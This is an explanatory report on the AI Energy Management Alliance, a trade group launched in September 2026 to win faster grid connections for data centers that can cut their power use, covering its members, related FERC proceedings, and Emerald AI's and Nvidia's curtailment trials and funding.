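# Who joined the AI Energy Management Alliance at its launch in September 2026

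## What is the AI Energy Management Alliance, and what does it ask for?

The AI Energy Management Alliance is a US trade group that wants data centers to get a faster connection to the electricity grid if they can cut their power use on request. Three companies launched it on September 16, 2026: Google, the chip designer Nvidia, and Emerald AI, a startup that makes software for managing how much power a data center draws. These three are the founding members. Other companies and organizations joined them as launch partners, among them the AI developer Anthropic and the utility National Grid. (A utility delivers electricity to customers over its own wires, at rates that regulators set.)

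The alliance plans to press federal and state regulators, grid operators and utilities to change the rules for connecting large customers. It also wants to work out with utilities how "flexible" data centers, meaning those that can reliably draw less power from the grid when asked, should operate once connected.

### Why a large new customer waits

Grids store very little electricity, so power plants and wires have to be able to meet demand at every moment. Utilities therefore build for the peak, the few hours of the year when demand is highest, often a very hot afternoon when air conditioners are running. Much of that equipment stands idle for the rest of the year. In *Data centers can be good citizens* (2026), Varun Sivaram, who has a stake in the argument as the founder and head of Emerald AI, puts average use of the US grid at only half of its capacity. Abraham Silverman, a Johns Hopkins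 researcher with no part in the alliance, describes the same mechanism in Heatmap News' *AI Heavyweights Team Up to Promote Demand Flexibility* (2026). He explains that the hottest or coldest day of the year is what makes a new transmission line necessary, and that the line then raises costs for everyone.

A made-up example shows why this matters for a data center. Suppose a region's plants and wires can deliver 10,000 megawatts, and its customers draw 5,000 megawatts on average and 9,800 on the worst afternoon of the summer. A developer wants to connect a 500-megawatt data center. The region has plenty of spare capacity for it in nearly every hour of the year, but on the worst afternoon total demand would reach 10,300 megawatts. The region would therefore have to add 300 megawatts of plants and lines that would sit almost unused for the rest of the year. If the data center could cut its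 demand by 300 megawatts for those few hours, the region could put off building them.

Interconnection is the process and physical work of connecting a large customer or a power plant to the grid. The customer applies, and engineers study how the new demand would affect nearby lines and substations. If something would overload, they list the upgrades needed, and the full connection waits until someone has paid for and built them. In *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*, Nvidia's post on the launch, Parker (2026) points out that these procedures developed around customers whose demand is flat and constant. A data center that could reduce its demand at peak times therefore tends to get no credit for it. Sivaram writes that a new US data center can wait a decade or more for its connection, which is presumably the long end of the range.

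The new sites are also very large. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, suggests counting a new single site as a "large load" if it has a peak of 50 megawatts or more, connects at high voltage, and does not share its connection with a power plant. The definition appears in FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), which concerns PJM, the regional grid operator for the Mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest. A regional grid operator is an independent body that runs its region's transmission grid and power market. The order cites an August 2025 forecast that PJM's peak demand will grow by 32 gigawatts (32,000 megawatts) between 2024 and 2030, with 30 of those gigawatts coming from data centers. One utility in the region, AES Ohio, expects more than 6.3 gigawatts of new demand by 2032,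 which would nearly triple its present peak.

### How a data center can draw less

The alliance wants to apply an old idea called demand response to data centers. In demand response, a utility or grid operator pays or requires its customers to use less electricity when the grid runs short. A factory might stop a production line for the afternoon, for example. Traditional demand-response customers are already connected to the grid and receive money for cutting back. Data center developers mostly want to be connected soon, so the alliance proposes a faster connection as their reward.

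Software can slow or pause computing jobs that are not urgent, or shift them to another hour or another site. How much work can be delayed depends on its type. A long batch job can wait until evening, but a chatbot user needs a prompt answer. A data center can also use batteries during the peak and recharge them afterwards, or start its own generators if it has them. The chips then keep running as before while the data center draws less power from the grid. The industry calls a temporary reduction in power drawn from the grid "curtailment", whether it is ordered or agreed.

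### The bargain

The alliance proposes that a data center that commits to cutting its power use in the grid's worst hours should get a faster or larger connection than one that insists on full power around the clock. According to *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers* (Harder, 2026), Sivaram told reporters that only facilities whose ability to cut demand is "verifiable and enforceable" should qualify.

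Those two adjectives matter most. In the made-up region above, the utility skips 300 megawatts of construction because the data center has promised to use less power when asked. If the data center still draws its full 500 megawatts on the worst afternoon, everyone else faces the shortage. The utility cannot fix this quickly, since the lines it did not build would take years. A planner who doubts the promise therefore has good reason to build anyway, and then the data center gains nothing by being flexible. The exchange works only if somebody can measure the reduction and the data center faces a consequence for failing to deliver it.

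Sivaram argues that other customers should welcome the deal because the grid's costs are largely fixed. Wires cost about the same whether or not they are busy, so when they carry more electricity, the cost per unit falls. He cites an estimate by the Brattle Group, a consultancy, that rates fall by about 3.4 percent for each 10 percent gain in utilization, and he estimates that flexibility could free up 100 gigawatts of capacity on the existing grid. The argument holds only if the data center doesn't add to peak demand, which would require new construction, and pays its share of the grid's costs. Otherwise, the saving shrinks or disappears.

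Sivaram also argues against the main alternative, which is for data centers to generate their own electricity. Developers who cannot get a grid connection are already building such campuses. He thinks this makes AI more expensive and raises costs for the public grid, because private power systems compete with it for the same turbines and transformers. He adds that utilities lose a well-paying customer whose revenue could have funded upgrades. The point about turbines seems right, though a flexible data center that relies on its own generators will need some of the same equipment.

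### The four principles

Parker's post describes the alliance as "technology-neutral" and "performance-based". Technology-neutral means that a data center should qualify on the same terms whether it cuts demand with software, batteries or a gas turbine. Performance-based means that the rules should be based on how fast a data center's draw from the grid falls, how long it stays down, how predictable the response is, and how the facility behaves in an emergency. Parker gives no figures for any of these, and does not say how many hours a year a data center would have to be available or what the penalty for failing would be.

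He then lists four principles. The first is that a facility's obligations for ride-through, curtailment and contingency response should be settled before it connects. Ride-through means staying connected during a brief grid disturbance, such as a dip in voltage. Contingency response is what the facility does in an emergency, typically when a large power plant or line suddenly fails and the grid needs relief within moments.

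Ride-through, the ability to stay connected during a grid disturbance, matters even for data centers that can cut their power use on request. Supply and demand have to match from second to second, so a large, unexpected drop in demand upsets the grid just as a sudden surge does. On July 22, 2026, after a routine disturbance on the transmission system, data centers drawing nearly 3.9 gigawatts in PJM's region switched to their own generators without warning. PJM (2026) calls it the largest such transfer in its history and reports effects on voltage and frequency across the entire Eastern Interconnection, the linked grid that serves most of the eastern half of the continent. From the data centers' side, the event looked much like curtailment, because the generators started and the draw fell, but the grid operator had not requested it. On November 16, PJM asked FERC to approve rules that would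 keep data centers connected through such disturbances.

The second principle calls for standard technical requirements, performance metrics and sharing of operating data. A developer who builds in several states would then not have to prove the same capability differently to each utility, and the operators could see what a data center is doing in real time.

The third principle describes the fast lane of quicker, "risk-adjusted" pathways for customers whose commitments are credible and verifiable. Parker does not explain the adjustment, but it probably means that a data center with a well-proven ability to cut its power draw would get a quicker pathway or more power than one with only a plan.

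Under the fourth, the cost of connecting a data center should reflect its actual effects on the system, including benefits. Parker's examples of benefits are avoided grid upgrades and better ramping capability, the ability to raise or lower power quickly as conditions change. A flexible data center could therefore pay less to connect than an inflexible one of the same size.

### The predecessor

The alliance is technically a relaunch of the Advanced Energy Management Alliance, which dates from 2014 and lobbied for demand-response companies, whose customers were large users of electricity in general. Sivaram told reporters before the launch that the old group had become largely inactive by 2026. In a post, Parker calls the new alliance "first-of-its-kind", which is fair for its narrow focus on AI data centers but not for the organization. The new group kept the initials AEMA, so older documents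 that use them refer to a body with a different purpose. Frank Lacey, whom Heatmap News describes as an energy policy veteran, leads the new version. It is unclear whether any of the old member companies carried over, and Harder's account of the relaunch does not mention any.

### Why it launched in September 2026

Data centers had become unpopular. On the day of the launch, AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, published a survey with the University of Chicago's energy policy institute. According to Harder, 84 percent of Americans said they were concerned about data centers' effect on local electricity prices. More than half were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41 percent a year earlier. Democrats and Republicans were almost equally likely to want developers to pay for the grid upgrades that their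 data centers need, at 79 and 76 percent.

The alliance can answer the worry about prices, because a data center that avoids the peak should require fewer upgrades. Its fourth principle is harder to sell, because people who want developers to pay may dislike a formula that gives some developers a discount, even an earned one. Sivaram conceded to Harder that power-flexible data centers are "a wonky topic".

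The other reason for the timing was a chance to influence federal policy. On June 18, 2026, FERC issued orders to all six regional grid operators it regulates: PJM, the Midcontinent operator MISO, Southwest Power Pool, and the operators for California, New England and New York. Texas has a separate operator that is not in this group. FERC preliminarily found that the operators' tariffs, which set out their rates and rules, appear unjust and unreasonable because they do not deal adequately with large new customers. Each operator had 60 days to defend its tariff or propose changes, and 30 days to explain how it would secure enough generation. FERC's *RTO/ISO Show Cause Orders* (2026), a set of staff slides, estimates that the orders will affect 200 million Americans in more than 30 states.

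FERC named five areas for reform, including the process for studying new connections, protection against shifting costs onto other customers, and new transmission services for flexible large loads. The last of these matters most to the alliance. In its order to PJM, FERC describes such loads as large customers "willing and able to limit their energy withdrawals" under certain conditions, which is very close to the alliance's idea of a flexible data center.

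Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes that the orders do not themselves change any tariff or prescribe rules that the operators must adopt. According to FERC's fact sheet, state commissions also keep their authority over retail rates and terms, and the states remain responsible for preventing cost shifts among retail customers. This helps explain why Sivaram promises to press the alliance's case in state capitals as well as in Washington.

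In *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026), Commissioner David LaCerte warns that FERC will dictate solutions if the operators fail to find their own. The operators could ask for a pause in the proceedings, and their proposals arrived in mid-November, about three months after the original 60-day deadline. *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) reported five sets of proposals on November 19. Ten days later, *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026), from an investor newsletter, reported all six, including Southwest Power Pool's.

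New England's proposal is one example of a flexible service. Headwaters Wire's *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026) reports that the grid operator would create a category of "non-firm" loads, customers without a guarantee of full power at all times. The operator could cut their power, fully or in part, when the price of electricity rises above $250 per megawatt-hour. Applications would open on June 1, 2027, with a $50,000 fee and a $150,000 study deposit. A price trigger like this is at least easy to verify, because everyone can see when it has been reached.

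In October, FERC rejected most of an earlier PJM plan to curtail large loads that did not come with matching new generation. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, reports that FERC saw the plan as an intrusion on state jurisdiction and as apparently discriminatory. FERC was objecting to curtailment that the operator imposes on new customers without their own supply. The alliance instead wants curtailment to be a commitment that customers offer in return for faster connection, and FERC has been more receptive to experiments in that direction. In a June order, it praised Southwest Power Pool's "innovative and proactive steps" on large loads, which include a conditional form of service.

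PJM's November proposal would study requests from large customers and power plants together in a one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. Some of the customers it is meant to help are unhappy with it. Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, writing for an association of corporate energy buyers, argues that the change would slow both new power plants and new connections.

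## Who were the members at launch, and why do the counts differ?

The alliance launched with 21 members, made up of three founding members and 18 launch partners. *Google and Nvidia launch alliance for flexible data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists all of them, citing the alliance's launch announcement. Most other coverage names only a few of the best-known companies and gives a total, and these totals differ.

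| Member | Role at launch | Type | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerald AI | Founding member | Software startup | Makes Emerald Conductor, software that lowers the power draw of server clusters when the grid is short |
| Google | Founding member | Hyperscaler | Runs very large cloud data centers and develops AI models |
| Nvidia | Founding member | Chip designer | Designs AI chips and offers software for managing a data center's power |
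| Anthropic | Launch partner | AI developer | Develops the Claude models |
| Analog Devices | Launch partner | Chipmaker | Makes chips for sensing, signal processing and power control |
| National Grid | Launch partner | Utility | Delivers electricity and gas in New York and Massachusetts; also runs networks in Britain |
| AES | Launch partner | Power producer and utility owner | Owns power plants, and local utilities in Ohio and Indiana |
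| RWE | Launch partner | Power producer | German company with wind, solar and battery projects in the US |
| Constellation | Launch partner | Power producer | Owns the largest US fleet of nuclear plants and sells electricity to businesses and homes |
| NRG | Launch partner | Power producer | Owns power plants and sells electricity to homes and businesses |
| Calibrant Energy | Launch partner | On-site energy provider | Installs batteries and other energy systems at customers' sites |
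| Camus | Launch partner | Grid software | Makes software that helps utilities manage their networks |
| ClearPath | Launch partner | Policy nonprofit | Promotes clean-energy policy in Washington, mainly among conservatives |
| Encoord | Launch partner | Grid software | Makes software for simulating and planning energy networks |
| Fluence | Launch partner | Battery supplier | Sells large battery systems and the software to run them |
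| Generate Capital | Launch partner | Infrastructure investor | Finances, owns and operates clean-energy and other projects |
| GridUnity | Launch partner | Grid software | Makes software for handling applications to connect to the grid |
| PassKey | Launch partner | Unclear | No description in the launch list |
| Splight | Launch partner | Grid software | Makes software for getting more capacity out of existing power lines |
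| Verrus | Launch partner | Data center developer | Designs data centers for flexible power use |
| Voltus | Launch partner | Demand-response company | Pools many customers' batteries, generators and demand cuts |

Harder calls AES a utility, while Sivaram calls it a power producer. Both are right, since the company owns power plants as well as utilities such as AES Ohio. Constellation called itself the country's largest producer of emissions-free energy in a 2025 press release. It is also a large electricity retailer, so it deals directly with the kind of customer that might be asked to use less power.

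Voltus operates a virtual power plant. It signs up many separate customers who have a battery or a generator, or who can use less power for an hour, and offers their combined capacity to the grid as if it came from one plant. Google, one of the founding members, was already a Voltus customer. *Google signs 100MW distributed energy resource VPP agreement with Voltus for PJM* (Bonner, 2026) reports that the two companies made a three-year deal three months before the launch.

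PassKey is the only company whose business is unclear. Its name adds to the confusion because passkeys are also a common way of logging in to websites without a password.

Some companies that work closely with the founders are missing from the list. In March 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced a project on flexible data centers with Emerald AI and six energy companies: AES, Constellation, Invenergy, NextEra Energy, Nscale Energy & Power and Vistra. Only AES and Constellation were on the alliance's launch list, but a reader could mistake all six for members because Parker links to the project in the launch post and writes that the alliance will "broaden that work". Parker also includes regional grid operators among the bodies that the alliance convenes, but none of the 21 members is a regional grid operator.

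### Why the counts differ

The total of 21 has better support than any of the other figures because anyone can check it by counting names. Deutscher (2026), in *Nvidia, Google and Emerald AI launch flexible data center consortium*, arrives at the same total, with three founding members and "18 other companies". That is only modest extra support, since both writers may have relied on the same announcement. ("Companies" is also slightly off, because ClearPath is a nonprofit.)

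Sivaram writes in Fortune that Emerald AI is founding the alliance with Google and Nvidia, and that it launches with "18 member companies". The 18 almost certainly counts only the launch partners, not the three founders, because the four examples Sivaram gives (Anthropic, National Grid, AES and NRG) are all launch partners. Much of the confusion comes from readers seeing the phrase on its own and naturally taking 18 as the total.

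Nexithon Technologies' *The fastest way to connect a data centre* (2026), a commentary for investors, goes further and refers to "eighteen founding members". According to its summary, Google, Nvidia and Anthropic joined 15 other companies to launch the alliance, which puts at least two of the founders among the 18. This cannot be right, because Stan names 18 launch partners in addition to the three founders, Emerald AI, Google and Nvidia. Calling all 18 "founding members" also gives Anthropic, National Grid and the other launch partners a status that only those three companies have.

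Harder, writing in Axios, counts "20 companies and organizations", one fewer than the full list and two more than the number of launch partners. Harder names six of the launch partners as examples but does not give a full list or explain the count. Axios later corrected a polling figure in the same article but did not change the count of 20. The reason for the discrepancy is unknown.

According to the list, the whole alliance had 21 members at launch. The figure of 18 counts only the launch partners, and "18 founding members" is wrong.

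### What separates a founder from a launch partner

The founders started and announced the alliance, and Heatmap News describes them as teaming up to lead it. Few other differences between the founders and the other members are known. Parker attributes the lobbying and the technical work to the alliance as a whole, and none of it to the founders alone.

The launch partners appear to be full members. Sivaram calls them member companies, and Heatmap News counts Anthropic, NRG and Constellation among the group's members. Deutscher says the other 18 companies back the alliance, which could also describe outside supporters who lent their names. "Launch" probably refers to when they joined, in which case a company that signs up next year could be a member without being a launch partner.

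It matters more whether the founders have more power than the launch partners, which is not clear from the public accounts. Trade groups often sell membership in tiers, and the companies that pay most may get board seats and more influence over the group's lobbying. If the alliance works that way, the three founders could set its positions even though there are 18 launch partners. If each of the 21 members had one vote, a majority would be 11, so the founders would need at least eight launch partners to vote with them. Parker's post gives no fees, tiers, voting rules or board members, and neither Harder nor Deutscher reports any. Parker directs companies interested in "membership opportunities" to the alliance's website.

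Frank Lacey, the alliance's executive director according to Stan, also helped run its predecessor. When that group launched, Electricity Forum's *Demand response providers launch new organization* quoted him as vice chair of its board, representing the demand-response company Comverge. The relaunched alliance presumably has a board too, but its current members can't be inferred from this.

Lacey may also have a connection to one of the founders. The Org's *Frank Lacey*, an undated online directory entry, describes a consultant with the same Comverge background who holds an advisory role at Emerald AI. If the entry is accurate and the role continues, the alliance's top employee also advises one of the three companies that created it. A directory entry is weak evidence, and such overlaps are common in small trade groups, but this one would still be worth knowing about because so little else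 is public about who controls the alliance.

### Do members have to cut their power use?

Nexithon Technologies describes ride-through, curtailment and contingency response as obligations that "every member agrees to accept before it is allowed to connect". If that were true, Google, for example, would have accepted a duty to reduce its data centers' draw from the grid by joining.

Parker's post does not support this. It lists the same three obligations in the same order, but as part of the first of the alliance's four principles. That principle is about data centers in general, whoever owns them, and contains no promise by the members. Parker comes closer to the investor commentary in writing that the alliance "is setting clear rules for facilities", but setting rules for an industry does not mean the members have already agreed to obey them.

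The rules also seem to be unfinished. According to Deutscher, the alliance's first priority is to develop best practices, and its goal is to "encourage" data center builders to put them in place before new facilities start up. It will also encourage companies to share technical data. Members could hardly have accepted detailed duties in September if the alliance had yet to work them out, and the word "encourage" suggests that compliance will be voluntary.

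The membership also casts doubt on Nexithon Technologies' description of a shared rulebook for how the members' data centers will behave, because most of the 21 members are not in the business of running data centers. Google runs them on a vast scale, Verrus develops them, and Anthropic needs them to train and run its models. Most of the others sell something that a flexible data center could use, such as electricity, batteries or software. A duty to curtail would mean little for ClearPath, which has no data center, and it would be backwards for National Grid, because a utility is normally the one asking for the reduction.

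Utilities and grid operators, not the alliance, also decide who gets connected, under rules that federal and state regulators approve. Nexithon Technologies seems to recognize this elsewhere in the same commentary, where it says the alliance's purpose is to define a flexible data center's obligations to the grid before anyone files a connection request. That is much closer to Parker's account, and it describes a position the alliance can argue for before regulators.

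Some members have obligations to cut their demand under their own contracts. Tyler Norris, who works on energy markets at Google, told Harder that the company has committed 1 gigawatt of reducible demand through agreements with utilities across the country. If one of those agreements required a data center to cut 50 megawatts on request and the data center failed to do so, the utility could apply whatever penalty the contract contains. Google would owe the reduction even if it had never joined the alliance, and joining does not extend the duty to its other sites.

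The alliance may have a membership agreement with stricter terms, or may later make its standards a condition of membership. Nexithon Technologies cites no such agreement when it makes the claim. On the public evidence, members have signed up to develop standards and lobby for them together. That could still constrain them, since a company that has publicly supported "verifiable and enforceable" flexibility will find it awkward to resist those terms at its own sites.

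### Changes since the launch

No company appears to have announced joining or leaving the alliance between the launch and early December 2026. The investor commentary, published on October 4, puts the membership at 18, but it repeats the mistaken launch count, so it isn't evidence that three members had left. The alliance was inviting new members from its first day, so a small company could have joined without making the news.

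An undated list of "AEMA members" may be the predecessor's, so a name on it that is missing from the 21 isn't evidence that anyone left.

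## What do Emerald AI and Nvidia, which sell the technology, bring and gain?

Emerald AI and Nvidia are the founding members that sell flexibility to other companies, Emerald AI through Conductor and Nvidia through its own software, DSX Flex. Sivaram argues that flexible data centers already work, citing the two companies' joint trials and Google's demand-response contracts.

### How Conductor responds to a grid signal

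A utility or grid operator starts the process by sending a request. Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius' *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), a white paper about a trial in London, lists what a request contains: how soon the cut begins, how deep it is, how long it lasts, and how quickly the power must fall and rise again. (EPRI, the Electric Power Research Institute, does research for the power industry, and Nebius is a cloud company.)

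Conductor then needs information on which jobs can wait. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes four tiers. A Flex 0 job must not slow down. A Flex 1 job may lose up to 10 percent of its average speed over three to six hours, a Flex 2 job up to 25 percent, and a Flex 3 job up to 50 percent. Customers can label their own jobs or let Emerald AI's software predict the labels, according to NVIDIA's *How AI Factories Can Help Relieve Grid Stress*. Flex 0 mostly covers live work such as a chatbot's replies.

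Within a site, Conductor has three ways to save power. It can cap the power of the chips, which makes them run slower. A light cap slows most jobs only a little, but a tighter cap slows them more. Conductor can also pause a job, which saves more power, or take away some of the job's chips and let it continue on the rest. Before it pauses or shrinks a training job, it saves the job's progress so that the job can resume where it stopped. The software can also send work to a data center in another region, which helps with chatbot queries that can't wait but can run elsewhere.

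A simulator predicts how much power each option would save and how much it would slow each job. Conductor can then follow a "greedy" policy, which concentrates the slowdown on the most flexible jobs to spare as many others as possible, or a "fair" one, which spreads the slowdown according to how much each job can tolerate.

During the event, Conductor keeps reading the chips' power use and adjusting its commands, because jobs start and finish all the time, changing the total. In London, jobs often started or finished several times an hour, without warning to the software.

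How much power a data center can cut depends heavily on its mix of jobs. In one of the four mixes that Colangelo and colleagues used, Flex 0 jobs occupied 14 of the 32 servers. If all the servers drew equal power, the other 18 would have to cut theirs by 44 percent to reduce the total by 25 percent. Another mix had no Flex 0 jobs, so a 25 percent cut from each server would be enough. A data center that mainly serves chatbot users would be closer to the first mix, or have an even larger share of Flex 0 jobs, and would probably need batteries or a second site.

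### What Nvidia adds

Nvidia describes DSX Flex as a software library that connects AI data centers to grid services. It is part of a reference design that other companies can follow when they build a data center around Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. According to Deutscher, DSX Flex takes signals from utilities' equipment and optimizes how the data center uses the grid, its own generators and its batteries.

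DSX Flex overlaps with Conductor, and the companies don't clearly distinguish the two products. Roughly, DSX Flex provides the built-in links between the chips, the site's equipment and the grid, while Conductor works out what each job should give up. Conductor can also coordinate the batteries and generators.

The reference design also covers sites that can't wait for a grid connection. A developer could start with generators and batteries on site, connect later, and then use the same equipment to supply the grid or draw less from it. In *Efficiency at Scale*, Troy presents this as a single architecture for computing, power and control.

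Nvidia's larger contribution is probably its reach. Without it, a startup would have to sell Conductor to one operator at a time and adapt it to each site. The London white paper describes a plan to make flexibility a built-in feature that Nvidia's cloud partners, such as Nebius, could adopt.

### The Phoenix trial

In May 2025, Colangelo and colleagues tested Conductor on 256 of Nvidia's A100 chips in an Oracle data center in Phoenix. Most of the team worked for Emerald AI, and the others came from Nvidia, EPRI and the utility Salt River Project. The utility partners required the cluster to cut its power by 25 percent from its average level, hold the cut for three hours, and take 15 minutes to ramp in each direction. The cluster also had to stay below its earlier level afterwards, because running all the delayed jobs at once could create a new peak.

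Conductor met these requirements on May 1 and May 3, during the peak hours of two local utilities. It also replayed a California emergency from August 2020, cutting power by 15 percent and then by a further 10 percent. The trial consisted of 33 experiments with 212 jobs. Every experiment reached its power target, and no job slowed down by more than its tier allowed.

This is good evidence that the control method works on a cluster of this kind. But the cut was only about 25 kilowatts, since 256 chips draw about 100 kilowatts at their typical maximum of 400 watts each. The team had also profiled every job in advance, which would be harder with paying customers who submit new work all day.

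Slides that Emerald AI presented in June 2026 give a 40 percent cut for Phoenix, but the 25 percent in the paper is much better documented. The higher number may come from one of the other experiments.

### The later trials

The same slides list five completed trials, which used 736 chips between them.

| Trial | Nvidia chips | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 256 A100 | A 25 percent cut for three hours |
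| Chicago | 80 H100 | Jobs of unknown type |
| London | 96 B300 | Requests without warning from National Grid and EPRI |
| Illinois and Virginia | 160 H100 | Moving work between regions |
| Oregon | 144 GB300 | Cuts over several days, using Nvidia's DSX software |

The London trial is the best documented of the later ones. Over five days in December 2025, National Grid and EPRI sent 22 requests to a cluster that drew about 130 kilowatts. These requests contained more than 200 separate power targets, and the cluster met them all. (National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* speaks of more than 200 "grid events", apparently counting the targets.)

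One surprise request simulated a 2019 lightning strike, after which about 1.1 million British customers lost power. Conductor cut the cluster's draw by 30 percent within 40 seconds. In another test, it made a 40 percent cut in about a minute. The white paper compares this speed to that of industrial batteries, which is generous because grid batteries can respond in about a second. Software has the advantage over long periods. Conductor held a 10 percent cut for more than ten hours, while a typical grid battery runs out after two to four hours.

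The highest-priority jobs ran at 98.8 percent of their normal speed during the ten-hour test. That is a small loss, but Sivaram was rounding up when he said that critical tasks in the pilots "kept chugging along at 100% performance" (quoted in Blum, 2026, *Emerald AI and Nvidia aim to offer the fast pass*). The London jobs were also all training runs of various kinds, and NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam* calls the high-priority work "simulated", so the trial doesn't show whether the users of a real chatbot would have noticed a difference.

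The trial in Illinois and Virginia came closer to addressing that question. Emerald AI reported in a press release that the software moved AI queries from Virginia to Chicago during a winter peak in Virginia and kept response times low, but it gave no figures for the delay or the power saved. Moving work also requires spare chips at the receiving site and a grid there that isn't short of power at the same time. The Chicago area and most of Virginia are both in PJM's region, so moving work between them can relieve Virginia's power lines but does little if PJM as a whole is short of power plants.

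In Hillsboro, Oregon, the utility Portland General Electric sent the commands. In a replay of the June 2021 heat wave, the cluster cut its power use by at least 25 percent for more than six hours on three consecutive days. It also sustained a response for 24 hours in a simulated emergency. The press release calls this the companies' largest joint demonstration. That is plausible because, although Phoenix had more chips, the newer chips in Hillsboro each use far more power. The release does not report how much the jobs slowed down.

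Sivaram counted six completed demonstrations in September 2026 but did not name the sixth. It may be a pilot in Santa Clara, California. In April, the City of Santa Clara's *Silicon Valley Power and Emerald AI Launch Pilot* (2026) announced that the city's utility would send signals to a data center where Nvidia runs its own AI work. The site would use both Conductor and DSX Flex to reduce its power draw at peak times. It would operate at a "multi-megawatt" scale, so at least ten times the size of the London cluster. The plan does not specify how deep or long the cuts would be, and the companies do not seem to have published any results.

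### The site in Virginia

The data center company Digital Realty is building a 96-megawatt site in Manassas, Virginia, where Nvidia and Emerald AI want to prove that the technology works at full scale. According to Emerald AI's slides, the site will have about 25,000 Vera Rubin chips, 34 times as many as the five trials combined. Cutting its power use by 25 percent would free up 24 megawatts, nearly a thousand times as much as in Phoenix. The site has at least three names: Aurora, the AI Factory Research Center and Project DS9.

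The Virginia site is running late. An earlier Emerald AI press release gave the first half of 2026 as the opening date. By March the companies were saying "later this year", and Sivaram repeated this in September. OneStop ESG reported in August that EPRI, PJM and the utility Dominion Energy were taking part in the testing. Neither Nvidia nor Emerald AI appears to have announced an opening by early December. Nvidia's December 1 press release puts grid flexibility at the top of its news summary, but the summary does not mention the Virginia site. A delay of this length is common in construction and doesn't suggest that the software has failed, but it has left the alliance lobbying without results from its main test.

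### What the trials leave open

The Phoenix team measured power at the chips, and the London team measured it at the chips and the racks that hold them. A utility cares about the whole site's power use, which is metered at the grid connection and includes cooling, pumps and other equipment. If the chips use 25 percent less power and the cooling takes time to follow, the site will at first cut its use by less than 25 percent. The London white paper identifies coordinating cooling across thousands of chips as a new difficulty at the Virginia site.

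The trials also don't show how many customers would accept a slowdown, because Emerald AI and its partners chose the jobs and assigned the tiers. A company that rents expensive chips may label everything Flex 0 unless it gets something in return. Colangelo and colleagues acknowledge this and write that contracts and incentives will have to change so that customers opt in. Greenbaum (2026), in *Nvidia And Google Form AI Energy Management Alliance*, also warns that the plan still has to win over data center developers.

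Grid planners also need a commitment that lasts longer than any trial can test. A utility that decides against building a power line relies on the data center to respond in every bad summer for decades, even if it changes owner or shifts from training to chatbots. In London, the cluster followed instructions for five days. Missing a target there would have embarrassed Emerald AI, but a data center operator under contract might decide that its computing is worth more than the penalty for not responding.

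The cuts may also be too small. The largest documented cut in these trials is 40 percent. In Britain, according to the white paper, a customer with a "non-firm" connection may have to give up to 100 percent of its power when the network is in trouble. Software alone can't do that without stopping the computing, so such a site would need batteries or generators.

### Who has invested in Emerald AI

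Emerald AI is a young company, and several of its investors have a stake in the alliance's success. Latitude Media's *Nvidia and Oracle tapped this startup to flex a Phoenix data center* reports that the venture capital firm Radical Ventures incubated Emerald AI, which also took part in an Nvidia program for startups.

Radical Ventures then led a seed round of $24.5 million, which Emerald AI announced in July 2025 along with the Phoenix results. Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia-backed Emerald AI reduces AI factory power grid stress* lists NVentures, Nvidia's venture capital arm, among the investors. On March 31, 2026, Emerald AI announced another $25 million. Blum reports that Energy Impact Partners led this round and that NVentures, Siemens, Samsung, Salesforce and GE Vernova took part. Blum puts Emerald AI's total funding by then at $68 million, so about $18.5 million must have come from outside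 these two rounds.

Emerald AI raised its largest round in August, three weeks before the alliance launched. Citing the company's announcement, *The fix for AI's power problem is turning it down* (Dina, 2026) reports that it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.05 billion. *Emerald AI Closed a $150 Million Series A* (HedgeCo.Net, 2026) says that Energize Capital and DCVC co-led the round, that Reuters independently reported the same amount and valuation, and that the company has now raised more than $220 million in total. The company's list of investors includes Nvidia again, and also RWE, one of the alliance's launch partners.

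Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, is an individual investor in Emerald AI. The company's slides also list David Rousseau as an adviser, without giving a start date. He is the president of Salt River Project, the utility that helped set and assess the Phoenix test.

### What the two companies gain

The alliance's proposals would create demand for Conductor, the software Emerald AI sells. Today a data center has little reason to buy it if the utility ignores flexibility when planning the connection. If flexible sites could connect years earlier, developers would pay a lot for software that helps them qualify.

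Emerald AI can also sell its software to utilities. In Santa Clara, the utility will use it to manage and dispatch the data centers in the pilot. This is convenient, but the same supplier would then help both the customer that promises to cut its power use and the utility that relies on that promise. A utility in this position should check the cuts against its own meter.

Nvidia owns a share of Emerald AI, but it probably has much more to gain from selling chips. A company that can't get power for a new data center has no use for the chips that would go in it. Marc Spieler, who runs Nvidia's energy business, told Blum that the technology could get "more AI factories onto the grid faster".

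The data center loses little by comparison. According to Colangelo and colleagues, the estimate that flexibility could free up 100 gigawatts assumes that data centers cut their power by about 25 percent for up to 200 hours a year. They describe this as far less than 1 percent of the time, but 200 hours is 2.3 percent of a year. A 25 percent cut for that long amounts to only 0.6 percent of a year's electricity. If computing falls in proportion, a site that opens one year sooner gains more computing than it would lose to curtailment in a century.

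The 100-gigawatt estimate is also connected to Emerald AI through its lead author, Tyler Norris, who was then at Duke University and is now at Google. Axios' *Nvidia stakes new startup that flips script on data center power* names him as one of the startup's advisers in 2025. The estimate is therefore not fully independent support for the alliance's case, though this doesn't make it wrong.

### Is this a conflict of interest?

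Companies have a clear conflict of interest when they help write rules that reward their own products. They also have most of the data, because they ran the trials, so regulators may find it hard to argue with them about what is technically possible.

The alliance's answer is the technology-neutral approach that Parker describes, under which a developer could qualify with batteries without buying anything from Emerald AI. Competitors would also benefit. The News International's *Google, Nvidia, Anthropic bet on smarter grids for AI’s power crunch* (2026) mentions Google's own software and the energy company Enel X, which uses data centers' backup power supplies.

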